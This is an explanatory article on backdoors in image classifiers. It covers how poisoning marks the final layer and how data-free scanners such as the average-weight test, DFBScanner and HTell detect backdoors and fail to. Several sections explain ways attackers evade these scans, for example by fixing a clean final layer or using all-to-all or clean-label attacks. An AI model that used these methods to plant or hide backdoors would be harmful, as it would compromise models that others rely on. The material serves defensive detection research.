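# Backdoors and the final classification layer: why it reveals them, and when a scan of it fails

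## Backdoors, the final layer and what a scanner can read from it

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which process the picture through layers of arithmetic. The numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes the network return a label an attacker chose in advance whenever the picture contains a certain pattern or change, called the trigger. The network works normally on pictures without the trigger, so ordinary testing misses the backdoor. Much of the literature calls a backdoor a trojan.

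Several research groups have built detectors that look for backdoors in the final layer alone. These detectors rely on the assumption that a backdoor leaves a detectable trace in that layer. Other researchers point out that the earlier layers can implement the backdoor entirely, leaving no trace in the final one.

### A stop sign with a yellow sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) created a backdoor in *BadNets* that later papers often use as an example. Their network finds US traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. To plant the backdoor, they added training pictures of stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3 percent of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered pictures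 was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a network of the same design trained without the backdoor. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 82.9 percent, while accuracy on warning signs rose. But a customer without a clean network for comparison would have little reason to find 82.9 percent suspicious. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

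The yellow square is called the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants the network to give inputs that contain the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of normal inputs that the network classifies correctly, here 89.3 percent. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class, here 90.3 percent. The attacker needs a high attack success rate and also high clean accuracy, because the customer would reject a network that often misclassifies normal inputs.

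Backdoors also differ in which classes they affect. An all-to-one backdoor sends triggered pictures of every class to a single target. An all-to-all backdoor gives each class its own target. Gu and colleagues made a network classify each triggered handwritten digit as the next digit up, and it failed to do so on only 0.56 percent of triggered images. The stop-sign backdoor has only one source class and one target. This difference matters for the final layer because Fields, Samragh and colleagues assumed a trigger that works on every class when they proposed, in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), that a backdoor leaves a mark in that layer's weights.

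An attacker can plant a backdoor in several ways. The most common in the research literature is data poisoning, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoor detection that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. The attacker adds examples containing the trigger to the training set, and the model learns the backdoor during ordinary training. An attacker who runs the training can also alter the procedure, for instance by changing the formula for the error that training tries to reduce. Someone with access to the finished weights can edit them directly, in the stored file or in the memory of a running system. Reese and colleagues also list malicious changes to the architecture, which a scan of weights could not find. The method affects how much control the attacker has over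 the final layer. An attacker who controls the training or edits the weights can decide where in the network the backdoor settles, while one who only contributes data leaves that largely to the victim's training run.

### How the network arrives at a label

Every layer except the last belongs to the feature extractor, a function f that turns a picture x into a list of numbers f(x), the features. The final layer turns the features into one score per class. For each class i it stores a class weight vector w_i, with one weight per feature, and a single extra number b_i, the bias, and it computes

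z_i = w_i · f(x) + b_i

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the products. The score z_i is the logit of class i, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. In ResNet-18, a common and fairly small image network, f(x) has 512 entries, so a ten-class version has 5,120 weights and ten biases in its final layer, out of roughly eleven million parameters. The head of a network is the classifying part at its end, which may be the final layer alone or several layers.

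Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by the rule p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), so they are all positive and sum to one. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The class with the highest logit gets the highest probability.

Cross-entropy is the usual measure of error during training. For a picture with label y, it equals −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to y. On a poisoned picture, y is the attacker's label. The error is near zero when p_y is close to one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Training changes the weights of all layers in small steps that lower this error.

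### The auditor's position

TrojAI concentrated on inspecting models after training, because organisations often take models from vendors or open repositories and never see the training data. Fields and colleagues likewise designed for someone who bought a trained network and can read its weights, but has none of the data and, having outsourced the training, probably has little computing power. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who has the network's structure and the parameters of its last layer, but no graphics processor and no pictures. Researchers call detection under these conditions data-free. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same lead author, defines this strictly, so the auditor lacks even substitute pictures that resemble the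 training data.

The first paper proposes DFBScanner, a static scan of the final layer that reads the stored weights and biases without running the model. The companion paper proposes HTell, which feeds random numbers into the head and analyses the resulting scores.

Both papers emphasise speed. Many older detectors search for the trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse (2019) computes the smallest change to a set of pictures that would push them all into that class, and it treats a class that needs an unusually small change as suspect. Every step of the search runs the network forwards and backwards, and the search is repeated for each class, so the computation grows with the size of the network and the number of classes. MM-BD (2024) and BARBIE (2025) don't need real pictures but still run an optimisation for each class. Yu and colleagues timed these detectors against their own method,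 DFBScanner, which ran on an ordinary processor while the other detectors had two graphics cards available. The table gives the average time per model.

| Detector | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | Small photographs (CIFAR-10), 10 classes | Traffic signs, 43 classes | TinyImageNet photographs, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 3.8 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 73 minutes | over 24 hours |
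| BARBIE | 1.5 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 60 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| MM-BD | 2 seconds | 16 seconds | 66 seconds | 30 minutes |
| DFBScanner | about 1 ms | about 1 ms | about 1 ms | about 1 ms |

DFBScanner's developers timed the competing methods themselves, and the timings leave out loading the model. DFBScanner also requires preparation before the first scan. To set its thresholds, the team trained 1,024 models (160 clean, 864 with backdoors), so someone needs data and computing power even if the auditor has neither. These caveats are small compared with the difference in speed. At the rates in the table, screening a thousand 200-class models on one machine would take about 220 days with BARBIE and about a second with DFBScanner.

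The other reason the developers give for scanning quickly is that a recent attack can plant a backdoor in a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds. The attack's speed matters less for a file in a repository, which an auditor can spend an afternoon checking. It does matter when an attacker changes weights in a running system and the defender has to repeat the check continually.

In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and needed little compute, but worked best on smaller models and when reference models were available. They judged trigger search to be arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

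Researchers score a detector by its true-positive rate, the share of backdoored models that it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. Some count a detection only if the detector also names the right target class. According to Reese and colleagues, hidden triggers have not yet been found in the wild, so an auditor should expect them to be rare. Even a low false-positive rate can then produce more false alarms than real finds. If ten out of 10,000 downloaded models contain a backdoor, a scanner that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean models will raise about a hundred false alarms. False positives were a problem throughout TrojAI, partly because a network that is bad at one class can look much like a network with a backdoor.

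### Computing the label and recording the backdoor

The final layer calculates the logits, so a model labels a stop sign "speed limit" only if this layer gives that class the highest logit. Yu and colleagues write in the DFBScanner paper that the final layer "critically determines the backdoor manifestation", and they offer this as a reason to look for traces in its parameters. But a logit depends on both the layer's weights and the features it receives, and a backdoor can work through either, so the layer's role in computing the label doesn't by itself show that its parameters contain traces.

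A made-up example illustrates the difference. A network has three features, which respond to red octagons, white plates with digits, and yellow squares, in that order. The class weight vector for "stop" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "speed limit" is (0, 1, 0), and the biases are zero. An ordinary stop sign produces the feature values (4, 1, 0). This gives logits of 4 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", so the network classifies the sign correctly.

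Suppose that putting the sticker on the sign changes the features to (4, 1, 5). With the current weights, the logits are still 4 and 1, so the attack fails. It succeeds only if the yellow-square feature's weight for "speed limit" exceeds its weight for "stop" by more than 0.6. For example, if the "speed limit" weights are (0, 1, 1), "speed limit" wins by 6 to 4. The extra weight is stored in the model file, where a scanner might find it.

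Suppose instead that the attacker's training changed the feature extractor, so that the sticker turns the features into (1, 4, 0), close to what a real speed-limit sign would produce. With the original final-layer weights, "speed limit" now scores 4 and "stop" scores 1, so the attack works. Because the final layer is identical to a clean model's, no scan of that layer alone can tell the two models apart.

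Researchers write δ for the feature shift, the change that the trigger causes in the features. In the example, δ is (0, 0, 5) when the sticker has a dedicated feature and (−3, 3, 0) when the extractor disguises the sign. Real networks can contain something like the dedicated feature. In the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign networks (the last layer that scans the image for local patterns), Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. But two more layers stood between those neurons and the final layer, so the finding does not show what the final layer's weights looked like.

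Even when a backdoor does change the weights, the auditor has to recognise the change without a clean version of the suspect model to compare it with. The change must stand out against the other classes in the same layer or against other models, and clean networks also differ from one another. The change can also take different forms. In the models that Yu and colleagues examined for DFBScanner, the target class sometimes had visibly larger weights, but in one model its weights looked ordinary on average and its bias was the largest of any class.

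The dispute is over whether a backdoor must make the stored weights of the final layer look different. This is not true of every possible backdoor, and the scanners' designers do not claim it is. Yu and colleagues concede that an attacker who holds a clean final layer fixed and trains only the rest can evade DFBScanner, though with lower clean accuracy and attack success. Fields and colleagues called their signature a hypothesis and argued for it under stated conditions, including training with cross-entropy and features that are never negative. Proponents argue that most known attacks, under ordinary training, change the final layer enough for a scanner to detect, and that an attacker who avoids this must give up some performance.

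## Why ordinary training marks the final layer

Two arguments suggest that a backdoor should show in the final layer. Fields and colleagues trace how poisoned examples change the target class's weight vector during training. Yu and colleagues, in the DFBScanner paper, start from the lead in score that a triggered image needs and work back to the weights and biases that could produce it. Both arguments apply to an attacker who trains all the layers in the ordinary way.

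### How poisoned examples push the target's weights

Cross-entropy training changes the final layer by a simple rule. After a picture x with label y, the class weight vectors move as follows, where η is a small positive step size:

w_y ← w_y + η (1 − p_y) f(x)

w_j ← w_j − η p_j f(x), for every other class j

Each training step moves the labelled class's weight vector towards the picture's features and the other classes' vectors away from them. The steps shrink as the network assigns the label a higher probability. After training, each class's weight vector is therefore its random starting value plus a weighted sum of feature vectors, with positive weights for pictures labelled as that class and negative weights for the others.

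For example, a network might have three classes, A, B and T, and four features. A picture of class A has features (3, 0, 0, 0), and early in training the network gives it probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.2 for T. With η = 0.1, A's first weight rises by 0.12, while B's and T's first weights each fall by 0.06.

An attacker who wants T as the target adds a trigger to the picture and labels it T. Suppose the trigger adds 2 to the fourth feature, which clean pictures never use, so the features become (3, 0, 0, 2). If the probabilities are unchanged, T's weight vector moves by (0.24, 0, 0, 0.16), partly towards the trigger's feature and partly towards the feature of an ordinary A picture. Poisoned B pictures likewise push T's vector towards B's features. T becomes the only class whose vector accumulates positive multiples of features from every class.

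Fields and colleagues add that in most common image networks the features come out of a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The features are then never negative, so a push in their direction can only raise weights or leave them unchanged. They therefore expect the target class's mean weight to end up higher than the other classes' means.

For each feature, the classes' weight changes in a training step add up to zero. In the poisoned step above, T's first weight gains 0.24, A's loses 0.18 and B's loses 0.06. A rise in the target's mean weight should therefore come with a fall elsewhere. Fields and colleagues saw this in speech-recognition networks poisoned with the TrojanNN attack, where the target's mean weight was higher than in a clean counterpart and every other class's mean was lower. The attack starts from a trained network, builds a trigger that strongly excites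 chosen internal neurons, and retrains only the layers after them.

However, each clean A picture in the example lowers T's first weight by 0.06, so four of them undo the 0.24 gain from one poisoned picture, and clean pictures usually far outnumber poisoned ones. Clean pictures don't change the fourth weight, because their fourth feature is zero. So the gradient argument gives the direction of each picture's effect on the weights, but it doesn't prove what those effects add up to.

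The evidence from trained networks fits a partial cancellation. Fields and colleagues plotted the weights of three representative backdoored models from the TrojAI collection. In two of them, the target's weights had moved from negative values to a cluster of small positive ones. In the third, the whole distribution had shifted slightly upwards. The highest class mean also tended to stand further apart from the rest when a larger share of the training data was poisoned, with a correlation of 0.27 for triggers made of small coloured polygons and 0.51 for photo filters applied to the whole picture. Neither correlation is high for shares that ranged from 2 to 50 percent, so the amount of poison explains only a little of the variation.

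The target class's mean can rise and still not stand out. In an age-classification network, the target's mean rose and the other means fell, as predicted, but the target's mean had started unusually low and rose only slightly.

### The lead that a triggered picture needs

A trigger has to overcome the network's confidence in the true class. Yu and colleagues state this as a condition on the logits. For a triggered picture x̂ and every class j other than the target T,

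(w_T · f(x̂) + b_T) − (w_j · f(x̂) + b_j) > m

where m is some positive margin. Writing the triggered features as f(x) + δ, the clean picture's features plus the feature shift, splits the condition into two parts:

[(w_T − w_j) · f(x)] + [(w_T − w_j) · δ + (b_T − b_j)] > m

The first bracket is the clean part. When j is the picture's true class, this bracket is normally well below zero, because the network classifies the clean picture correctly. The second bracket is the backdoor part, and it must be large enough to cancel that negative value and still leave the margin.

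Researchers who know the trigger can estimate δ directly. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) takes the average features of triggered pictures at a chosen layer, subtracts the average for the same pictures without the trigger, and scales the result to length one. This gives one typical direction for the whole set, although δ can differ from picture to picture.

Suppose that clean training has given the small network the weights below, with no biases.

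| Class | Weights | Mean weight | Logit for a clean A picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1, −1, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| B | (−1, 2, −1, 0) | 0 | −3 |
| T | (−1, −1, 2, 0) | 0 | −3 |

The trigger again adds 2 to the fourth feature, so δ is (0, 0, 0, 2). The clean part of the condition for T against A is −9. The backdoor part is zero because all the fourth weights are zero, so the attack fails even though the trigger changes the features. If only T's fourth weight changes, T wins once that weight exceeds 4.5, since twice the weight must exceed 9. At 5, T's logit is 7 and beats A's 6. The same weight also makes the model classify triggered B pictures as T, and it doesn't affect clean pictures. The change raises T's mean weight from 0 to 1.25.

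Ordinary training would spread this change over the classes. With equal numbers of poisoned A and B pictures, and the other weights unchanged, T's fourth weight would rise to about 3.3 while A's and B's would fall to about −1.7. The class means would be 0.83 for T and −0.42 for the others. The gap would still be 1.25, because the outcome depends only on differences between logits.

The zeros in the fourth column match a pattern described in the HTell paper. Yu and colleagues write the product w_T · δ as the length of w_T times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. Citing earlier studies, they say that δ tends to be at right angles to clean features, so the cosine starts near zero. The training rule makes this plausible, because clean training builds w_T out of clean features and gives almost no weight to a direction that no clean picture uses. In the example, raising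 the fourth weight to 5 brings the angle down from 90 to about 26 degrees. The case for a mark is strongest when the shift stays at right angles to what clean training has built, because the final layer then has to change for the backdoor to work.

### Large shifts, small shifts and the bias

At each step, a poisoned picture raises the target's weights and also raises its bias by η(1 − p_T). In the DFBScanner paper, Yu and colleagues distinguish three cases by the size of the shift and how it is divided between the weights and the bias.

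When δ is large, triggered pictures form their own cluster in feature space, and training turns w_T towards δ and lengthens it, as in the example. When δ is small, lengthening the whole vector achieves little, because it multiplies a small number and also strengthens the response to clean features. Training instead adjusts only the components of w_T that lie along δ, or it raises b_T. Training can also change w_T and b_T together. Softmax links the classes, so any increase in either one also affects the probabilities for clean pictures, and training has to balance the two to fit both clean and triggered pictures.

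In the example, changing the bias and the weights together can shrink the mark in the weights. If T has a bias of 4, its fourth weight needs to exceed only 2.5. With that weight at 3, a triggered A picture again gives T a logit of 7, but T's mean weight is 0.75 instead of 1.25. The margin on clean pictures becomes narrower, and T's probability for a clean A picture rises from about 0.01 percent to 0.7 percent. Changing the bias alone is not enough. Without any extra weight, T would need a bias above 9 to win on triggered A pictures, and it would then win on clean ones too.

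The first two cases do not follow from the inequality, which by itself suggests the opposite, because a larger shift needs less weight. If the trigger added 20 to the fourth feature, any weight above 0.45 would be enough, and if it added only 0.5, the weight would have to exceed 18. The claim that large shifts go with large weights depends instead on how training updates the weights. Each step is proportional to the features, so a large δ makes the weight grow faster. But the step also contains the factor 1 − p_T, which approaches zero as the network's probability for the target approaches 1.

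Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, worked out which effect wins for a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. This is a fair stand-in for a final layer trained on fixed features. Their data are two overlapping clouds of points, and the attacker moves a share of one cloud by a distance α in a fixed direction and flips the labels. For squared error, which is easier to analyse than cross-entropy, the learned weight in the trigger's direction is approximately

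Aα / (B + Cα²)

with A, B and C positive and independent of α. The weight grows with the trigger's strength up to α = √(B/C) and then declines. Under the two-class form of cross-entropy it also reaches a peak and then decays towards zero, because poisoned points far on the correct side of the boundary hardly contribute to the gradient any more. In a ResNet-18 trained on two classes of small photographs with 5 percent poison, attack success followed the same rise and fall when the trigger used in testing stayed at one strength. That experiment tracked the attack's success and not the final-layer weights, so it supports the theory only indirectly for deep networks. Still, the large-shift case needs an upper limit. Past a certain point, a stronger trigger leaves a fainter mark.

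A smaller amount of poison has a similar effect. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a linear classifier on comparable data. They found that for small amounts of poison, the classifier's weights tilt towards the trigger's direction in proportion to the share of poisoned examples times the trigger's strength. The trigger then moves a test picture along that direction, so the attack's effect grows with the square of the trigger's strength. An attacker who uses a hundred times fewer poisoned examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong. By the same proportions, the weights tilt a tenth as much when the attack succeeds.

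Real networks also learn new features, so Seddik and Seddik added one learned feature to their model, the square of the input's component in an adjustable direction. When that direction lines up with the trigger, an attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger only about three times as strong. This makes the backdoor easier to plant, but it still appears in the last step of the calculation because the classifier needs a non-zero weight on the new feature. That weight is zero when the feature is at right angles to the trigger in the model's adjusted geometry. With only one learned feature, though, the model cannot represent an extractor that gives triggered pictures the features of real target pictures.

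The networks that Yu and colleagues inspected for DFBScanner fit the three cases loosely. They plotted the features and final-layer weights of a handful of models trained on CIFAR-10. In five models, the triggered features were clearly separate from the clean ones, and three of these had much larger weights for the target than for other classes. The fourth was the ResNet-18 mentioned earlier, whose bias stood out instead of its weights; its trigger was a faint image blended over the picture. The fifth was a PreActResNet-18, a variant that applies ReLU before each convolution. Its trigger reduced the picture's colour depth, and its target weights had a long tail of low values. An EfficientNet and a GoogLeNet gave the target the largest weights even though their triggered and clean features overlapped. Reese and colleagues also conclude from TrojAI that a backdoor's effect on the weights varies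 with the task and the depth of the network. The three cases are better read as ways of satisfying the inequality than as a rule for predicting the mark from the size of δ.

### Longer or shorter weight vectors

There is also some evidence that a backdoor disturbs a pattern found in clean networks. Networks that continue training after they have fitted every training example tend towards neural collapse, in which the class weight vectors have equal length and point as far away from one another as possible. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), Gu, Javidi, Fields and colleagues reasoned that a trigger that favours one class should break this symmetry. They measured the spread of the vectors' lengths (the standard deviation divided by the average). On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, the spread was 0.009 for a clean model, 0.017 with 1 percent poison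 and 0.053 with 5 percent. On German traffic signs it rose from 0.18 to 0.28 with 20 percent poison. The clean traffic-sign model was already far from symmetric, so the backdoor's effect is much harder to recognise there without a clean model for comparison.

This supports the claim that poisoning changes the final layer, but it complicates the claim about direction. In ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, the target's weight vector was consistently shorter than the others, whereas the large-shift case predicts a longer one. A vector's mean can rise while its length falls if large negative weights become small positive ones, as in the TrojAI models described above. The two findings are compatible with the gradient argument, but not with a general rule that a backdoor lengthens the target's vector. Gu, Javidi and colleagues trained most of their models for 350 passes through the data, about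 230 more than they needed to fit it, while Yu and colleagues used 100 passes on CIFAR-10. Neither team tested whether the length of training explains the different findings.

### Where each premise matters

Unlike the margin argument, the gradient argument requires features that are never negative. In the HTell paper, Yu and colleagues fed random noise through several feature extractors and found non-negative features in ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, but features of both signs in EfficientNet and PreActResNet-18. When features have mixed signs, moving a class's weights towards a picture's features can lower their mean. Suppose the trigger in the example raises one unused feature by 2 and lowers another by 2. Weights of 2.5 and −2.5 on these features again bring T's logit to 7 but leave T's mean weight at 0, so the mean doesn't reveal the mark in the weights.

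The split into f(x) and δ does not depend on ReLU either. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies a backdoor direction in the features of transformers, a different family of image networks, and reports that making the weights orthogonal to it removes the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. Feature signs do not explain every failure of the average-weight test. In the 2026 retest, the test failed on PreActResNet-18, as expected, but it also missed nearly all patch-triggered VGG-16 models on CIFAR-10, even though VGG-16's features are non-negative.

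Fields and colleagues also assume that the trigger works on pictures of every class. If it works on only one source class, the target's vector accumulates features from both that class and the target class, and the contrast with other classes weakens. In the example, if the trigger should turn A pictures into T but leave B pictures as B, and T's fourth weight is 5, then B's fourth weight must exceed 0.5 for triggered B pictures to stay B. If that weight is 1, B's mean weight is 0.25, and the gap between T and the next class narrows from 1.25 to 1. By the margin argument, the weights must still change, but the change is spread over more classes.

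An all-to-all backdoor removes the single outlier altogether. Suppose the trigger sends A to B, B to T and T to A, and shifts every picture's features by the same δ. Along δ, B's weights must beat A's by enough to overturn A's clean lead, T's must beat B's, and A's must beat T's. But these three differences always add up to zero:

(w_B − w_A) · δ + (w_T − w_B) · δ + (w_A − w_T) · δ = 0

They cannot all be positive, so no final layer can produce this backdoor from one common shift. The extractor has to shift pictures of different classes differently, which puts part of the backdoor outside the final layer. Every class is also a target, so there is no reason for one mean to stand out. The premise also fails for clean-label attacks, which poison only pictures that already belong to the target class, so the target's vector never receives positive pushes from poisoned pictures of other classes.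 Yu and colleagues warn in the HTell paper that neither type of attack may produce a peak at a single class.

The gradient argument also assumes that the triggered features retain much of the source picture. This is reasonable for the simplest attacks, such as a small sticker that leaves most of a stop sign visible. In the speech-recognition networks, the target's mean rose by almost twice as much when TrojanNN targeted neurons in the first fully connected layer, and so retrained only the layers after it, as when it targeted the fourth convolutional layer. Fields and colleagues explain that attacking the later layer leaves the extractor largely unchanged, so the original features still reach the final layer. This is only a rough test because it compares one network of each kind. Photo filters, which alter the whole picture, also left a weak mark in more models than polygons did.

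If the source features do not survive, T's vector no longer accumulates features from every class, so the prediction about its mean is no longer justified. The inequality still holds, but a shift that replaces the source class's features with the target's is no longer at right angles to the clean weights, so those weights may already satisfy the inequality.

Both arguments fail if the final layer cannot change, because the extractor must then make an A picture's features resemble a T picture's, as with the disguised stop sign. Gu, Javidi and colleagues fixed the final layer in the symmetric pattern of neural collapse before poisoning a PreActResNet-18, and the attack still succeeded on 90.65 percent of triggered pictures.

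A final layer that is free to change may also never be trained on poisoned data. Some attackers put the backdoor in a pretrained extractor, which a customer then combines with a new head and trains on clean data for another task. The gradient argument gives no reason to expect a mark in that head, because no poisoned example has changed its weights. Yu and colleagues tested 120 such classifiers in the HTell paper, and the average-weight test detected three. HTell, which uses random inputs, detected 119. A head trained only on clean data can therefore respond abnormally when its extractor contains a backdoor, but neither argument explains why.

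## The average-weight test of 2021 and its retest in 2026

The gradient argument implies that the target class ends up with a higher mean weight than the other classes. Fields and colleagues turned this into a test that needs only the final layer's weights. An auditor averages each class's weight vector and checks whether the highest average stands apart from the rest. In 2021, the test separated backdoored networks from clean ones almost perfectly on some collections. On a more varied collection in 2026, it missed more than a third of the backdoored networks.

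### From class averages to a single score

To decide when a number stands apart, Fields and colleagues used Dixon's Q test, a statistical test from around 1950 for finding a single outlier in a small sample. The auditor sorts the class averages from lowest to highest, m_1 to m_C for a network with C classes, and computes

Q = (m_C − m_{C−1}) / (m_C − m_1)

Q is the gap between the two highest averages as a share of the full range of averages. It is close to 0 when the top two classes are nearly level and close to 1 when the highest average is far above a tight group of the others. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant or adding the same amount to every class average leaves Q unchanged. Summing each class's weights instead of averaging them also gives the same Q, because every class has the same number of weights.

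Suppose a network with eight classes has these averages, in thousandths: −12, −9, −6, −4, −1, 2, 4 and 20. The gap between the top two is 16 and the range is 32, so Q is 0.50. This is above 0.468, the critical value for eight numbers at 90 percent confidence, so the auditor flags the network and names the class with the average of 20 as the likely target. At 95 percent confidence the critical value is 0.526, so the same network would pass.

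The confidence level assumes that a clean network's averages behave like random draws from a normal distribution. Eight such draws would produce a gap this wide at the top or bottom about one time in ten. The backdoor test considers only the top, so it would flag about 50 of every thousand clean networks. Real class averages may also not follow a normal distribution. Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation in final-layer weights differs between architectures and datasets. They suggest setting the threshold from a large set of known clean and backdoored networks, if the auditor has one.

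Q depends on only three of the averages, so one unusual clean class can hide the target. If the lowest average in the example were −30 instead of −12, Q would drop to 0.32. If instead another clean class had an average of 15, Q would drop to 0.16. If the backdoor pushed the target's average below all the others, the target would only widen the range and lower Q.

### The 2021 experiments

Fields and colleagues ran the test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks from the TrojAI collection, which covered seven architecture families. Some backdoors used small coloured polygons as triggers, and others used photo filters.

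In the polygon results, the test missed 2 percent of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the clean ones at a cut-off of 0.38. A stricter cut-off of 0.492 reduced the false positives to 1 percent but raised the misses to 8 percent.

The results for photo filters are less clear, because the paper gives two different miss rates. According to its text, a cut-off of 0.30 missed 2 percent of backdoored networks and flagged 9 percent of clean ones. But its table pairs 9.0 percent false positives with 16.3 percent misses. The table also lists a much looser cut-off, which flagged 44.6 percent of clean networks and still missed 4.7 percent of backdoored ones. A stricter cut-off can't miss fewer backdoored networks than a looser one, so if the table is right, the 2 percent figure is wrong. The paper's headline claim of 98 percent detection with under 4 percent false positives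 matches only the polygon results.

Fields and colleagues also picked both cut-offs after seeing the scores of the networks they were testing, which tends to make error rates look better than they would be on new networks. For polygons the choice made only a modest difference, since a cut-off of 0.433, fairly close to the critical value in the example above, gave 4.5 percent misses and 1.8 percent false positives.

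The test made no errors on German traffic signs. The team trained 40 backdoored and 20 clean networks of a single design, and every backdoored network had a higher Q than every clean one. The backdoored networks differed in their target class, the corner of the picture that held the trigger, the trigger's size (2×2 to 12×12 pixels), and the share of training data that was poisoned (10 to 50 percent).

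Poisoning usually adds pictures to the target class, so a high average might only reflect a class with more training examples. The traffic signs allowed a check on this because their classes range from 210 training pictures for class 0 to 2,250 for class 3. Fields and colleagues trained one network with class 0 as the target and another with class 3, and the target's average was a clear outlier in both. Two clean networks trained in the same way had no notable outlier, despite the differences in class size. The team concluded that the signature is independent of the distribution of the training data. Four networks are weak evidence for such a general claim, but they make class size an unlikely explanation for the traffic-sign results.

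The test also identified the target in two face-recognition networks with about 2,000 classes each, which the TrojanNN attack had modified after training. It failed on the age-classification network, where the target's average had started unusually low. In the eight-class example, suppose the backdoor raised the target's average from 2 to 20 thousandths. If the average had started at −16, the same rise would have brought it only to 2, and Q would be about 0.13. An auditor would then see nothing unusual in the eight averages without the original network for comparison.

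### The effect of the poisoning rate

Fields and colleagues found modest correlations between poisoning rate and signal in the TrojAI networks, and inferred that an attacker has to choose between a strong attack and one that is hard to detect.

Yu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate more systematically in the HTell paper. They trained ResNets of three sizes on CIFAR-10 with eight patch triggers and two target classes, which gave 48 backdoored networks at each rate. The average-weight test found 32 of the 48 at 1 percent poison, 40 at 5 percent and 43 at 10 percent. For each size of network, it found the fewest backdoors at the lowest rate. It also flagged 9 of 60 clean networks.

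These counts support the link between poisoning rate and signal, but they weaken the claim that the attacker faces a hard choice. Yu and colleagues report high attack success rates for all the backdoored networks in their evaluation, so a backdoor can work with a poisoning rate of 1 percent. The paper doesn't break attack success down by poisoning rate, so using less poison may still reduce it. At 1 percent, the test still found two thirds of the backdoored networks, though it also flagged 15 percent of the clean ones.

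### The retest

The largest difference from the 2021 results appears in the DFBScanner paper. Yu and colleagues compared their scanner with earlier detectors, including the average-weight test, on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, most of them drawn at random from a larger collection. The average-weight test identified 64.08 percent of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 11.43 percent of the clean ones. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages the paper reports for each dataset.

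| Dataset | Backdoored networks identified | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 3 of 20 (15%) | 10 of 22 (45.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 10 classes | 102 of 180 (56.7%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 545 of 720 (75.7%) | 7 of 78 (9.0%) |
| TinyImageNet photographs, 200 classes | 119 of 280 (42.5%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |
| All | 769 of 1,200 (64.1%) | 24 of 210 (11.4%) |

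Traffic signs make up 60 percent of the backdoored networks and had the best detection rate, so they raise the overall figure. The unweighted average detection rate across the four datasets is about 47 percent. The failure on digits is the most surprising, because those backdoors all used the simple BadNets patch and the test flagged nearly half the clean networks. The digit percentages are rough because there were so few networks, but the test was clearly of little use on them.

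The choice of cut-offs doesn't obviously explain the poor results. Yu and colleagues found that fixed cut-offs stopped working well when the architecture or dataset changed, so they tuned a separate one for each combination. They used other networks for the tuning, as an auditor would have to, whereas the 2021 cut-offs came from the networks under test. But they report only one pair of error rates per dataset, so we can't tell how many backdoors the test would find if its false-positive rate were held to 4 percent.

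The two studies also count successes differently. In 2021, a backdoored network counted as detected if its Q was above the cut-off. In the 2026 comparison, most detectors apparently also had to identify the correct target class for a detection to count towards their true-positive rate. Yu and colleagues imply this in the HTell paper when they warn that BARBIE's rate is not comparable because BARBIE cannot identify a target. Some of the test's apparent misses in 2026 may therefore be networks that it flagged for the wrong class. Those alarms would still help an auditor who only wants to reject suspicious networks.

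On the same networks, Neural Cleanse identified 45 percent of the backdoored models and MM-BD 39 percent, both with more false positives than the average-weight test. BARBIE identified 88 percent but also flagged 59 percent of the clean networks. The 2021 test, which took about a fifth of a millisecond per network, therefore did better than several methods that need minutes or hours. It was still far too unreliable to screen a repository. In the earlier example of ten backdoored models among 10,000, it would correctly flag about six and raise more than 1,100 false alarms.

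### What had changed since 2021

The traffic-sign results allow the closest comparison, because both teams used the same dataset. The 60 networks in the 2021 test shared one design and the attacks used patches, while the 720 backdoored networks in the 2026 retest combined six architectures with ten attacks. Some of these ten attacks slightly warp the whole picture or add a different, nearly invisible pattern to each one. In the retest, Yu and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the training data, the lowest rate used in the 2021 traffic-sign experiment.

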